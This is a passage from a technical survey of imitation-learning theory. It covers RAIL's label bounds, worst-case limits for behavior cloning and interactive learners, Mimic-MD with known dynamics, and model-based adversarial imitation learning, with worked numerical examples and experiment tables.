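To see why, take an expert episode on which π′ fails to match the first t + 1 actions. Either π also failed to match the first t actions, or it matched them all. Episodes on which π failed have total probability 1 − A_t(π). If π matched the first t actions, running π would have produced the same states up to step t + 1 with the same probability. The probability of this second case is therefore at most the probability that π′ disagrees with the expert somewhere along an episode of π. That is at most Hε′, because the error rates of π′ average ε′ over the H steps.

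Each round therefore adds at most Hε′ to the probability of a mismatch. After H rounds this probability is at most H²ε′, and the lemma about reward turns it into a suboptimality of at most H³ε′. To reach ε, RAIL sets ε′ = ε/H³ and needs

H · N_a(ε/H³, δ/H)

labels. The bound has an extra factor of H compared with active forward training, which is the price of using one policy for all steps.

### Ninety-two labels or ten thousand

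This example uses H = 10 and a target suboptimality of ε = 0.1, and ignores constants and the dependence on δ. RAIL's classifiers need an error rate of 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. With N_a = log(1/ε′), that takes 9.2 labels per round, or about 92 over ten rounds. Active forward training needs an error rate of 0.001 and about 69 labels in total. For the offline learner, Judah and colleagues use the bound H · N_p(ε/H², δ), which gives 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 labels.

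The 2012 paper also has a logarithm in the offline count, H · log(H²/ε), although a few pages earlier it gives 1/ε for the passive classifier. Taken literally, that formula means the offline learner would need 69 labels, fewer than RAIL. The journal version, *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014), has H³/ε, which agrees with the 10,000 above.

That figure still exaggerates the saving, because it is an upper bound from an analysis that uses only one state from each demonstration. The lemma about reward gives a better bound. A policy that fits n demonstrations should mismatch a new expert episode with probability of about 1/n, again ignoring constants and the size of the policy class. A mismatch probability of ε/H = 0.01 is low enough, so 100 demonstrations, or 1,000 expert actions, are enough. This reduces RAIL's advantage from a factor of more than 100 to about 11.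 The 2024 analysis of behavior cloning also counts errors over whole episodes.

RAIL also needs far more simulated episodes. Each round may require about 10,000 unlabelled states, roughly as many as the labelled states a passive classifier would need, and each state comes from a separate episode. Ten rounds could use about 100,000 episodes and 92 labels. Because RAIL uses more episodes to reduce the number of labels, a 2024 lower bound for learners that ask the expert in only a few episodes does not rule out its saving.

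RAIL's guarantee can also be worse than that of offline learning. If the active classifier saves no labels, RAIL's bound becomes H · N_p(ε/H³, δ/H), or about 100,000 labels in the example, ten times the offline figure of 10,000. Judah and colleagues left open whether some algorithm could match offline learning in the worst case and still need exponentially fewer labels in the best case.

### When no policy in the class matches the expert

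These bounds assume realizability. Without it, a classifier is only guaranteed an error rate close to the best in its class, and that best rate depends on the training states. RAIL trains on whatever states its own policies visit, so its guarantee has to cover all of them. For each policy in the class, Judah and colleagues consider the lowest error rate that any policy in the class can reach on the states the first policy visits, and they define ε* as the largest of these rates. RAIL's suboptimality is at most (ε* + ε′)H³.

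More labels reduce ε′ but not ε*. With H = 10, the bound already allows a loss of 1 out of a maximum of 10 when ε* is 0.001, and it is vacuous when ε* is 0.01. For behavior cloning, the equivalent term is only H² times the best error rate on the expert's own states.

The difference can be very large. In the example of the car on the road with a ramp from the ditch, suppose the learner cannot tell the road from the ditch, so it must always drive straight, always swerve or always reverse. Behavior cloning picks "always straight", which matches the expert on the road and loses nothing. A policy that always swerves spends 1 step of 100 on the road and 99 in the ditch, where the expert would reverse. The best choice on those states, "always reverse", is wrong 1% of the time, so ε* is at least 0.01 and the bound on RAIL's loss is at least 10,000 in an episode worth 100.

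RAIL would do much better here than its bound suggests. Starting from "always swerve", it would first learn "always reverse". If reversing on the road keeps the car on the road, the next round would contain only road states, and RAIL would settle on "always straight". The bound is weak because it allows for every distribution the class could produce in every round. The label savings are also less certain in this setting, since active classifiers are known to achieve exponential label savings only when the best error rate in the class is small compared with the target error rate.

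### RAIL-DW on four tasks

The algorithm in the proof throws away its labels after every round and can spend many of them on states that only a bad early policy would visit. For their experiments, Judah and colleagues built RAIL-DW ("density weighted"), which keeps all labels and asks one question per round:

1. Train five policies on random resamples of the labels collected so far.
2. Run each policy for one episode and pool the states they visit.
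3. Score each state by how much a committee of such policies disagrees about the action there, multiplied by how common similar states are in the pool.
4. Ask the expert about the state with the highest score.

The density weight keeps the learner from asking about states that only one bad policy reaches. RAIL-DW was tested against four other methods. One takes labels in order along the expert's path. Two treat all states as equally likely, with one asking at random and the other asking where a committee disagrees most. The fourth is confidence-based autonomy, an earlier method by Chernova and Veloso in which the learner acts until its confidence drops below an automatically chosen threshold and then asks.

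The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a bicycle, controlling one of five units in a battle in the strategy game Wargus, and marking the stress on each letter of a word in the NETtalk dataset. In the NETtalk task, the state includes the learner's previous answers, so an early mistake can affect later answers.

| Task | RAIL-DW | Labels along the expert's path | Uniform sampling of states | Confidence-based autonomy |
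|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Optimal after 30–35 labels | Close to optimal after 100 | Poor | Learned fast, then stalled below the expert |
| Bicycle | Best | Behind RAIL-DW | Very poor | Slightly better than the expert's path |
| Wargus | Best by a small margin | Stopped improving after about 10 labels | Not tested | Close to RAIL-DW |
| NETtalk | Best | Behind RAIL-DW | Fairly good | Stopped asking too early |

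Uniform sampling failed on the bicycle because almost all of its queries were about bicycles that had fallen or were about to fall. It did much better on NETtalk. In a driving simulation that the 2014 paper added, uniform sampling with a committee performed about as well as the paper's method, since a label from almost any traffic situation helps a learner drive. Ignoring the expert's distribution therefore hurts the learner more when there are more states from which recovery is impossible.

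The expert's rule explains the cart-pole result. It is close to a single straight boundary, pushing one way when the pole rotates left and the other way when it rotates right. The learner's policies were linear too, so it only had to locate that boundary. Judah and colleagues plotted the questions and found that RAIL's clustered near the boundary, while most of the states along the expert's path lay too far from it to be informative.

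The offline baseline was also weak. A cart-pole episode lasted 5,000 steps, so 100 labels along the expert's path covered only the first 2% of a single demonstration, and neighbouring states in it are nearly identical. Spreading the same labels over several demonstrations might have worked better. On the other hand, the baseline came close to the expert with so few labels, which suggests that cart-pole is an easy task if the expert can demonstrate it at all. The case for active questions is stronger in Wargus, where a person can hardly control several units in real time but can say what one unit should do in a paused scene. However, the experts in the experiments were mostly hand-written programs, and each label counted the same no matter how strange the state was.

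The practical method in the 2014 experiments differs greatly from the one with the proof. On the bicycle task, the version that kept all labels and asked one question per round reached the expert's level after just over 50 labels. With 100 questions per round, performance got worse at first because the first hundred questions all came from episodes of policies that crashed early. The idealized RAIL resembles the 100-question version, and its proof doesn't cover asking one question per round or pooling labels across rounds.

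### Which policies allow a logarithmic saving

The count of 92 labels relied on N_a growing like log(1/ε). This holds for thresholds, but an imitation task can require the learner to find an interval. Suppose that at each of ten steps a robot stands at a random point in a long corridor. The expert stops in one short stretch and drives on everywhere else, and a robot that fails to stop there earns nothing from then on. If the stretch has probability 0.002 at each step, a learner that never stops loses about 0.002 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 0.11. This is more than the target of 0.1, so the learner has to find the stretch.

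Suppose the stretch can lie in any of 500 separate places. As with intervals on a line, each "drive on" answer rules out only one place, so the learner needs 250 questions for an even chance of finding the stretch. An offline learner needs about 346 expert actions, or 35 demonstrations, for the same chance, so choosing the questions saves less than a third of the labels. If the stretch is ten times shorter, both learners need ten times as many labels.

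Hanneke and Yang capture this difference with the star number. It is the size of the largest set of points on which some rule in the class can have any single label changed, without changing the others, by switching to another rule in the class. For thresholds the star number is 2, since only the points on either side of the threshold can change alone. For intervals it is infinite, because a rule that labels every point negative can be switched to a tiny interval that makes any single point positive. Without noise, an active learner needs in the worst case at least about as many labels as the smaller of the star number and 1/ε.

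Linear policies like those in the experiments may or may not allow an exponential saving in labels. Judah and colleagues cite boundaries through the origin, with data spread evenly over a sphere, as a case where active learning achieves it. But if the states lie on a circle in the plane and the boundary need not pass through its centre, a straight line can separate any one state from the rest, and the class behaves like intervals. Active learning can still save labels in such a class if the data distribution is favourable, but RAIL cannot choose its distributions, which come from its own half-trained policies. The 2014 paper therefore makes N_a depend on the distribution, and claims the exponential saving only if all the distributions that arise over the H rounds are favourable.

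Hanneke and Yang study learning from noisy labels, with a limit on how common nearly random labels are. Except at the model's extreme settings, active learning needs fewer labels in the worst case than passive learning for every class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity. Part of the gain comes from asking about the same point repeatedly and from not wasting questions on points where the label is nearly random. This gain does not carry over to RAIL's analysis, which assumes an expert who always gives the same answer in the same state.

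If a robot can choose freely between two actions in each of nine squares, the star number is 9, because the action in one square can change without affecting the other eight. With S unrelated states, the star number is S, so bisection does not help.

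## 2020–2021: Worst-case limits with a finite set of states

The 2010 reduction does not show how low a cloned policy's error rate can get with N demonstrations. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues worked this out and also asked what the best possible algorithm achieves in the worst environment. Their results apply to environments with a finite number S of states, where the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities.

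The expert may follow a different rule at each step, so the learner can't infer the right action in a state at step 4 from the right action in that state at step 3. The learner has to find the expert's action separately for each of the S × H combinations of state and step.

### What N demonstrations leave unseen

When the expert is deterministic, behavior cloning copies the expert's action at every pair that appears in the demonstrations and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. It can therefore make mistakes only at pairs missing from the demonstrations.

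Take a state that the expert visits at step h with probability p. All N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the clone's expected error rate at that step. With 999 demonstrations, these contributions are:

| Probability p of the state | Chance that no demonstration contains it | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 |
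| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.00037 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 |

Common states do little harm because the data almost always include them, and very rare states do little harm because the robot almost never meets them. The contribution is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), a state that the expert visits about once in the whole dataset. Even there it is at most 4/(9N). Adding up S states gives an expected error rate of at most 4S/(9N) at each step, and the 2010 bound of H² times the error rate then gives

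J(π_E) − E[J(π)] ≤ (4/9) · SH²/N.

With S = 52, H = 20 and N = 999, the clone loses at most 9.3 of a possible 20 on average. Bringing the bound down to 1 takes about 9,250 demonstrations. Doubling the episode length raises this to about 37,000 demonstrations, each twice as long. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, because seeing a deterministic expert act once in a state reveals the right action there. A second version of the bound holds with probability 1 − δ and adds a term on the order of √S · H² log(H/δ)/N.

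### A machine that jams

To show that no algorithm can do better in general, Rajaraman and colleagues built an environment out of the states that contribute most to the error rate. It can be pictured as a machine that receives one part at each step and has several buttons:

- At each step the machine receives a random part. There are S − 2 rare kinds, each with probability 1/(N + 1), and one common kind that accounts for the rest.
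- Each kind of part has one right button at each step. Pressing it earns 1 and brings the next random part.
- Any other button earns nothing and jams the machine. A jammed machine stays jammed and earns nothing until the episode ends.

The expert always presses the right button and earns H. The right button for each step and kind of part is chosen independently and uniformly at random, so a learner can learn nothing from the data about the right button for a kind of part it hasn't seen at that step.

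With 50 rare kinds, 5 buttons, 20 steps and 999 demonstrations, each rare part has probability 0.001 and is missing from the data with probability 0.37. The chance of meeting a missing part at any given step is therefore 50 × 0.001 × 0.37 = 0.018. The learner then guesses, and four guesses in five are wrong, so the machine jams with probability 0.015 per step. On average the learner earns 17.2 out of a possible 20, a loss of 2.8. Doubling the episode length to 40 steps more than triples the loss, to 10.1.

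These are averages over the random choice of right buttons. A learner that loses 2.8 on average must lose at least 2.8 with some assignment of the buttons. The same reasoning applies to every learner, so each one has an environment in which its loss is at least on the order of the smaller of SH²/N and H. Behavior cloning is therefore optimal up to a constant factor under these assumptions.

### Why asking the expert does not help

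In this setting, the interactive learner gets no demonstrations. It runs N episodes itself and can ask the expert what it would do in each state it visits. If it always asks and follows the answer, it collects the same data that an offline learner would get from N demonstrations, so it can do at least as well.

A learner that can query the expert can't do better on the jamming machine either. If it presses the button the expert names, it receives a fresh random part, just as in a demonstration. If it presses any other button, the machine jams and the rest of the episode contains no new parts. The learner therefore gets the most information by following the expert throughout. N labeled episodes then contain exactly the same information as N demonstrations, so the lower bound of SH²/N still applies, and DAgger and similar methods can't improve on behavior cloning in the worst case.

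This result limits the number of episodes but not the number of labels, and the two differ greatly on the jamming machine. Over 999 episodes, a learner that asks only about parts it has not yet seen at the current step, and otherwise presses the button it already knows, collects the same information as 999 demonstrations. At each step it meets the common part and about 32 of the 50 rare ones, so it needs about 650 labels, while 999 demonstrations contain 19,980 expert actions. It loses the same 2.8 with about a thirtieth of the labels. With a deterministic expert, such a learner never needs more than SH labels to match any number of demonstrations, though it still has to run as many episodes.

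### An expert who randomizes

Copying is harder to analyse when the expert chooses among actions at random. The natural learner plays each action as often as the expert did in the recorded visits to that state and step, and picks uniformly where it has no record. Even with a single state, the distance between the learner's action frequencies and the expert's shrinks only like √(|A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions, and multiplying this distance by H² gives a poor bound.

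Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this with a thought experiment. Suppose that for each pair of step and state, the expert samples an infinite list of actions in advance from its own policy, then takes the next action on the list each time it reaches that pair. An imaginary learner that always takes the first action on each list earns the same average reward as the expert. An episode reaches each pair at most once, so the first action is as good as a fresh sample.

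A real learner knows the first entry only for pairs that appear in some demonstration. If it plays those entries, it matches the imaginary learner until it meets a pair without a record, which happens in an episode with probability at most SH ln(N)/N. Each such episode loses at most H in reward, so the average loss is at most SH² ln(N)/N. The same bound holds for the learner that plays the recorded frequencies, because its average reward is the same. This bound matches the deterministic case up to a logarithmic factor, and interactive queries can't improve on it by more than that factor in the worst case.

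The average here is taken over datasets, so good luck in some offsets bad luck in others. In a one-step task, an expert who picks equally often between a button worth 1 and a button worth 0 earns 0.5 on average. After 100 demonstrations, the learner's frequencies are typically off by about 0.05 in either direction. Its average loss relative to the expert is zero, but with an unlucky dataset it loses about 0.05.

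### When the expert can clear the jam

The worst case seems at odds with practice, where DAgger often beats behavior cloning. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021), Rajaraman, Han and colleagues attribute this difference to the jam. Even the expert could not repair a wrong press on the machine above, so the recoverability μ is as large as H, whereas a driver can usually correct a small error. They therefore study deterministic experts in environments where one mistake lowers the total reward by at most μ if the expert acts from then on.

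An interactive learner then has an average loss of at most about μSH/N after N episodes. The proof uses the reduction of Ross and colleagues, in which the loss is at most μ times the expected number of mistakes on the learner's own episodes. Rajaraman and colleagues then bound the number of mistakes as a function of N using mirror descent, an online-learning method that gradually shifts probability toward the actions the expert names. The abstract of the 2021 paper includes logarithmic factors, and Xu (2022) derives a bound with an extra factor of log|A| in the seminar slides *On the Value of Interaction in Imitation Learning*.

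A simple count gives the rate without the logarithm. Suppose the learner asks for the expert's action in every state it reaches, copies the answers it has already received, and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. It can make a mistake at each pair of step and state only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, so it makes at most SH mistakes over N episodes. If it then picks one of its N policies at random, that policy makes at most SH/N mistakes per episode in expectation, and each mistake reduces the expected return by at most μ.

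Once N is at least SH, no interactive learner can improve on a worst-case loss of μSH/N by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues take the original machine and multiply every reward by μ/H. With H = 100 and μ = 2, each part is worth 0.02, and a jam at the first step loses 2 instead of 100. The loss of SH²/N shrinks by the same factor, to μSH/N. No policy can recover from a jam in this environment, but it still meets the definition of recoverability because a jam loses at most μ.

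Separating interactive from offline learning requires a different machine, with full-size rewards and a reset button that clears a jam and brings a new part. If pressing reset earns 1, a wrong press loses only that step's reward and μ is 1. If it earns nothing, μ is 2. The expert never jams the machine, so no demonstration shows which button is the reset. An offline learner that jams the machine has to guess, while an interactive learner jams it once, asks the expert, and remembers the answer for that step.

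The theorem requires at least as many actions as steps, |A| ≥ H. Then for every offline learner there is an environment with μ as small as 1 in which the learner loses on the order of SH²/N. The condition makes recovery by trial and error slow. With 5 buttons and 100 steps, an offline learner could try the buttons in turn and clear any jam within 5 steps. With 100 buttons, trying them in turn takes about half the episode on average if the jam comes early.

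Suppose the machine has 50 rare kinds of part, 100 steps, 100 buttons and a reset that earns 1. After 10,000 labeled episodes, the count above guarantees that the interactive learner loses at most 0.52 out of 100 on average. After 10,000 demonstrations, the best offline learner loses about 6, even if it tries a different button at every step of a jam. Doubling both the steps and the buttons doubles the interactive learner's guaranteed maximum loss and nearly quadruples the offline learner's loss.

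The table gives the worst-case rates for a deterministic expert, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Learner | No limit on the cost of a mistake | A mistake costs at most μ |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, N demonstrations | SH²/N | SH²/N, if the environment has at least H actions |
| Interactive, N episodes with labels | SH²/N | μSH/N |

The 2020 and 2021 results are consistent because they take the worst case over different sets of environments. If μ is allowed to be as large as H, the rate μSH/N becomes SH²/N, which is the 2020 result. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) describes the effect of a large μ in terms of error rates. When a mistake can reduce total reward by an amount on the order of H, an interactive learner must reduce its error rate to about κ/H to lose only κH.

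*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) cites the 2021 paper as showing that interaction can need far fewer samples when μ is much smaller than H. This is true in the worst case, with samples counted in episodes, but not every task with a small μ favours interaction. For example, without the rare parts, an offline learner would not jam the machine and would not need the reset button.

### Linear policies and a shared rule

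The bounds above grow with the number of states, so they don't help a robot that never sees the same camera image twice. The 2021 paper also covers experts whose choices follow a linear rule, even when there are infinitely many states. The learner knows d numbers, called features, for each combination of step, state and action. At step h, the expert picks the action with the largest weighted sum of features, using d weights that the learner doesn't know.

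Behavior cloning can learn such a rule separately for each step. With probability 1 − δ it loses at most on the order of

H² (d + log(1/δ)) log(N)/N.

The bound no longer depends on the number of states, but it still grows quadratically with H. It grows only linearly if the expert uses the same weights at every step. The proof treats a whole demonstration as one training example, with the sequence of H states as input and the sequence of H actions as the correct output. A learner that fits N demonstrations gets some action wrong in a new expert episode with probability about d/N, up to logarithmic factors, and then loses at most H. With d = 10, H = 100, δ = 0.05 and N = 100,000, and ignoring constants, the bound is 15 with separate weights and 0.15 with shared weights.

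Rajaraman and colleagues also studied in how many states the demonstrations determine the expert's action with certainty. A table of actions gives no information about a state missing from the demonstrations, but if the expert follows a linear rule, the demonstrations may leave only one possible action there. If the states are spread evenly around a circle and the expert's rule separates two actions with a line through the centre, 99 labelled states leave the action undetermined in about 2% of the circle on average. On a sphere in d dimensions, for large N, the undetermined share is about d^(3/2)/N up to logarithmic factors, compared with about d/N for a table with d entries. They did this work to extend MIMIC-MD, a 2020 method that uses known dynamics to reduce the dependence on H.

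The improvement from shared weights shows how much the quadratic rate depends on the assumption that the expert's rule can change at each step. If each kind of part on the first jamming machine has the same right button throughout the episode, the 999 demonstrations contain 19,980 parts, and the chance that a particular rare part is missing from all of them is about two in a billion. To cause trouble, the designer has to make each rare part about 20 times rarer, which lowers the learner's average loss from 2.8 to about 0.15. This improvement occurs even though the learner is still offline and doesn't query the expert, and jams are still permanent.

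## 2020–2025: Known dynamics, simulators and expert resets in place of more queries

In the example of the jamming machine with a reset button, an interactive learner does better than an offline one because the expert tells it which button clears a jam. A learner with the machine's wiring diagram can look this up. It can also work out the right button for a part that no demonstration contains, because every other button jams the machine and the expert's machine never jams. So some of the information in the expert's labels is about the environment, and a learner can get it in other ways. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers calculated how many fewer demonstrations a learner needs if it knows the dynamics, practises in a simulator, or starts its practice from states the expert visited.

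### Copying and matching with known dynamics

When the dynamics are unknown, every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least order SH²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues got below this limit with Mimic-MD (MD stands for "minimum distance"), an algorithm for a learner that knows every transition probability and has N demonstrations from a deterministic expert.

As an example, a robot drives along a corridor for up to 100 steps. At each step it has a chance of about 0.001 of being at a junction, where it must turn into the left or the right bay. It then stays in that bay until the episode ends. It has no other choices to make. One of the bays pays 1 per step, but the learner doesn't know which. The expert's turn can depend on the step, for example left at step 12 and right at step 13. With 1,000 demonstrations, Mimic-MD works as follows:

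1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves of 500.
2. Copy the expert in every combination of state and step that the first half contains. This half shows the expert's turn for about 39 of the 100 steps.
3. In the second half, find the demonstrations that enter a state missing from the first half. From that point on, record how often they are in each state and take each action at each step. About 30 demonstrations reach the junction at one of the other 61 steps, and the record shows how many of them are in each bay at any time.
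4. Use the known dynamics to calculate the same frequencies for every policy that copies the expert as in step 2. Return the policy whose frequencies are closest to the recorded ones.

The two halves must be separate because the first half, by definition, never enters a state that is missing from it.

Suppose the expert turns right at every step. At about 37 steps, none of the 1,000 demonstrations visits the junction. A clone that guesses "left" at those steps loses about 1.8 on average if the reward is in the right bay. Under Mimic-MD, the robots in the second half of the demonstrations end up mostly in the right bay, and only a policy that turns right at most of the missing steps reproduces this. Fitting the demonstrations better would not help the clone, because all policies that copy the recorded actions make the data equally likely.

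The improved rate comes from combining the two ideas. As long as a policy only meets states where it copies the expert, it loses nothing. An expert episode enters a missing state within its first t steps with probability at most about St/N, so the learner only has to estimate how this small probability is spread over S states. From N demonstrations it can do so with an error of about √(S/N) × √(St/N) = S√t/N. Matching the frequencies of all states, without copying, gives an error of about √(S/N). With S = 50, N = 100,000 and t = 100, the errors are 0.005 and 0.022. Summing S√t/N over all steps gives

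J(π_E) − E[J(π)] ≲ SH^(3/2)/N.

Mimic-MD also has a bound of H√(S/N), which is tighter when N is smaller than SH. For S = 50, H = 100 and N = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bound is 5 for Mimic-MD and 50 for behavior cloning.

The algorithm also works when the learner knows the dynamics only approximately or doesn't find the exact minimum in the last step, but its loss grows with the size of the error. Rajaraman and colleagues proved the better rate only for deterministic experts. For experts who randomize, their bound was the same whether or not the dynamics were known.

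### What the dynamics leave open

The corridor comes from *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, which uses it to prove that the factor H^(3/2) is unavoidable. Suppose the expert chose the turn for each step in advance by flipping a coin. After 1,000 demonstrations, the turns at about 37 steps are still unknown. The number of left turns among them has a standard deviation of about 3, so the probability that the expert ends up in the left bay remains uncertain by about 0.003. An early turn determines the reward of all later steps, and over the episode the uncertainty about the expert's total reward adds up to about 0.17. Doubling the episode length nearly triples this uncertainty, to 0.48.

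The learner can't avoid this loss by always turning left, because the reward may be in the right bay. More generally, a learner with known dynamics can calculate its own policy's total reward under any reward function. If that total were always very close to the expert's, the learner would have a very accurate estimate of the expert's total, and the data are not sufficient for such an estimate.

The proof shows that for every learner there is a three-state environment in which its loss is at least on the order of H^(3/2)/N with constant probability, provided N is at least 6H. With only two states, Mimic-MD's loss is at most on the order of H log H/N. The paper also shows that Mimic-MD can run in polynomial time. Its last step was first described as minimizing a function of polynomials of degree H, which is hard in general, but the same problem has a convex form. The lower bounds of the two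 papers are H^(3/2)/N and SH/N, and the upper bound is SH^(3/2)/N. The upper bound's dependence on H therefore can't improve, but neither paper rules out a rate such as (SH + H^(3/2))/N.

In the corridor, interaction doesn't help a learner who knows the dynamics. The robot has no choices before the junction, so its own episodes reach the junction as rarely as the expert's, and a thousand labeled episodes contain the same information as a thousand demonstrations. But a learner that can request a label at any state and step needs only 100 labels to know all the expert's turns. Knowing the dynamics can't replace these labels, because the turns depend on the expert's preferences.

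### When the expert is known to be optimal

These results allow for an expert who sometimes acts badly. The corridor becomes much easier if the learner knows that the expert is optimal for the true reward. An optimal expert always turns into the bay that gives the reward, so the learner knows the expert's policy after seeing one turn. If the reward were instead given for the turn itself, and the correct turn varied from step to step, the expert's turns would look random again. But a wrong guess would lose at most 1 in reward, and only in the one episode in a thousand that reaches the junction at that step.

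For this environment, the 2021 paper gives a simple policy that turns left with the same frequency as the expert did across all recorded turns, whatever the step. Averaged over datasets, the policy puts the robot in the left bay with the expert's probability, up to an error on the order of 1/N. This average is enough because no policy can beat an optimal expert, so the loss is never negative and a small average loss means large losses are rare. For any reward that makes the expert optimal, the loss is at most on the order of H log(NH)/N with probability 0.99.

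The same idea works for any single state in any environment. The Mimic-Mixture algorithm finds the policy that reaches the chosen state most often and the one that reaches it least often, and mixes them in proportions estimated from the demonstrations. On average, the mixture's probability of reaching the state is within about 1/N of the expert's, however long the episode. With three states and a reward only at the last step, this gives a loss on the order of 1/N up to logarithmic factors, compared with at least √H/N when the expert may not be optimal.

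However, the mixture changes with the chosen state. A single policy that matched the expert's probability for all states at once would lose at most about SH/N, without compounding errors, but the paper leaves open whether such a policy exists. Knowing that the expert is optimal helps only when the dynamics are also known. If they are unknown, the worst-case rate is SH²/N with or without that knowledge.

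### A game between a reward and a policy

Most learners have no table of transition probabilities but can practise in a simulator. Adversarial imitation learning uses this practice to solve

min_π max_r [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ],

where J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward r. One part of the algorithm looks for a reward under which the expert does much better than the learner, and the other looks for a policy that does well under that reward. The true reward is among the candidates by assumption. If no candidate separates the learner from the expert by more than ε, the learner's suboptimality is therefore at most ε, even though it never finds out which reward is the true one.

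On the keypad grid, suppose that each candidate reward gives 1 per step on one square. The expert's demonstration visits squares 1, 4, 7 and 8 once each and spends six steps in square 9. A learner that stays in square 1 falls furthest behind the expert under the reward on square 9, by 6. It then learns to go to square 9, perhaps along the bottom through squares 2, 3 and 6. This is as good as the expert if the charger is in square 9, but a reward on square 4 still gives the expert 1 more. A learner that followed only the newest reward would now stay in square 4 for nine steps, the reward would move back to square 9, and the algorithm would cycle. At least one of the policy and the reward must therefore be updated with a no-regret method, which takes all earlier rounds into account. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this for the policy, while maximum-entropy IRL does it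 for the reward.

The learner pays for this in environment steps, because every round brings a new reward and so a new reinforcement-learning problem.

### Demonstrations saved and episodes spent

Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, studied this setting with a finite number of states, A actions and a deterministic expert. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, report their counts for suboptimality ε, up to logarithms, as

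- SH^(3/2)/ε demonstrations, and
- H³S²A/ε² practice episodes, or H⁴S²A/ε² environment steps.

Li and colleagues write 1/ε in one place for the number of practice episodes, but only 1/ε² agrees with the conversion in their table. The adversarial method needs as many demonstrations as Mimic-MD, so practice can fully replace known dynamics in this bound. Ignoring constants, with S = 50, A = 5, H = 100 and a target of ε = 10 out of a possible 100, behavior cloning needs 50,000 demonstrations. The adversarial method needs 5,000, plus 125 million practice episodes of 100 steps each. That is about 2,800 practice episodes for each demonstration saved, which is worthwhile with a fast simulator but impossible on a physical robot.

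Li and colleagues replace the table of states with classes of candidates, which can also describe large environments. Their method, MB-AIL ("model-based adversarial imitation learning"), repeats the following steps for K rounds:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and add the episode to the data.
2. Choose a reward with a no-regret method, favouring candidates under which the expert's demonstrations earn more than the learner's episodes have so far.
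3. Keep every candidate model of the dynamics that explains the data almost as well as the best one.
4. Find the policy and the remaining model that together promise the highest total under the chosen reward, and use this policy in the next round.

At the end, the algorithm returns one of the K policies at random. The optimistic choice in step 4 makes the learner explore, because if the optimistic prediction is wrong, the next episode produces data that rule out the model it came from.

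The bounds use a scale on which the total reward of an episode is at most 1. Let n_R be the number of candidate rewards, n_P the number of candidate models and n_Π the number of candidate policies. Let σ_E² be the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any candidate reward, and σ² the same quantity for the most variable policy. Up to logarithmic factors, MB-AIL needs

- σ_E² log(n_R)/ε² + log(n_R)/ε demonstrations, and
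- [1 + σ²(d log n_P + log n_R)]/ε² + (d log n_P + log n_R)/ε practice episodes,

where d measures how many different observations it takes to tell the models apart. Neither count grows with the length of the episode, except through logarithms. The demonstrations only have to identify the reward, and practice provides the rest.

This saves more when the list of candidate rewards is shorter. If the learner on the keypad grid knows that exactly one of the nine squares has a charger, n_R is 9, while the grid has 1,953,125 policies. Nothing on the grid is random, so all the variances are zero. For ε = 0.05, the bounds then give about 44 demonstrations for MB-AIL and about 290 for behavior cloning, ignoring constants. With only one candidate reward, the learner needs no expert, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

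Behavior cloning has the advantage over MB-AIL when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random. Suppose the expert always pulls the third of several levers, which pays out half the time. One demonstration is enough to copy this. A learner that matches how often the expert wins must estimate that frequency, and its estimate is still typically off by 0.05 after 100 demonstrations, so it may choose a lever with slightly worse odds. In this setting, cloning needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations and MB-AIL needs on the order of 1/ε². Mimic-MD avoids the slower rate because it copies the expert wherever it can and matches frequencies only in the remaining states.

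Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds, using an environment where the first action decides whether the learner reaches a state with reward. Every algorithm there needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations and, if it has N demonstrations, on the order of σ² log²(n_P) e^(−N)/ε² practice episodes. They conclude that MB-AIL uses practice optimally, up to logarithmic factors, when demonstrations are few. However, the factor e^(−N) makes the practice bound shrink quickly as demonstrations are added. With about a million candidate models, σ² = 0.25 and ε = 0.005, the bound is about 1.9 million episodes without demonstrations but less than one after 15, while the first bound is about 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. The practice bound therefore matters mainly when the variance is so small that a few demonstrations are enough. The demonstration bound is more informative, since no amount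 of practice can replace demonstrations.

Li and colleagues trained neural networks with 64 demonstrations on three simulated bodies and averaged the results over three runs. OPT-AIL is an earlier adversarial method that doesn't learn a model of the dynamics.

| Body | Expert's score | Behavior cloning | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
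| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

The step counts are for reaching the best performance. On the humanoid, that must mean each method's own best, because OPT-AIL scored only a third as much as the expert. The model-based method needed between a quarter and a half as many steps as OPT-AIL. The scores for behavior cloning are less convincing. Spencer and colleagues had cloned an expert walker to within 3% of its score with 25 demonstrations, so some of the gap may come from how Li and colleagues trained their clones. Li and colleagues also tested whether rewards are simpler to learn than policies. On the walker, halving the reward network's units per layer hardly changed the score, while cutting the policy network's to a quarter reduced it from 4,170 to 705.

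### The tree and the expert's states

MB-AIL's bound is small if the learner has a good class of models to choose from. Without one, finding a policy for each new reward can take a number of steps exponential in the horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* shows this with the tree described earlier, in which the expert goes left at every step and each candidate reward is 1 at one of the 2^H leaves and 0 elsewhere.

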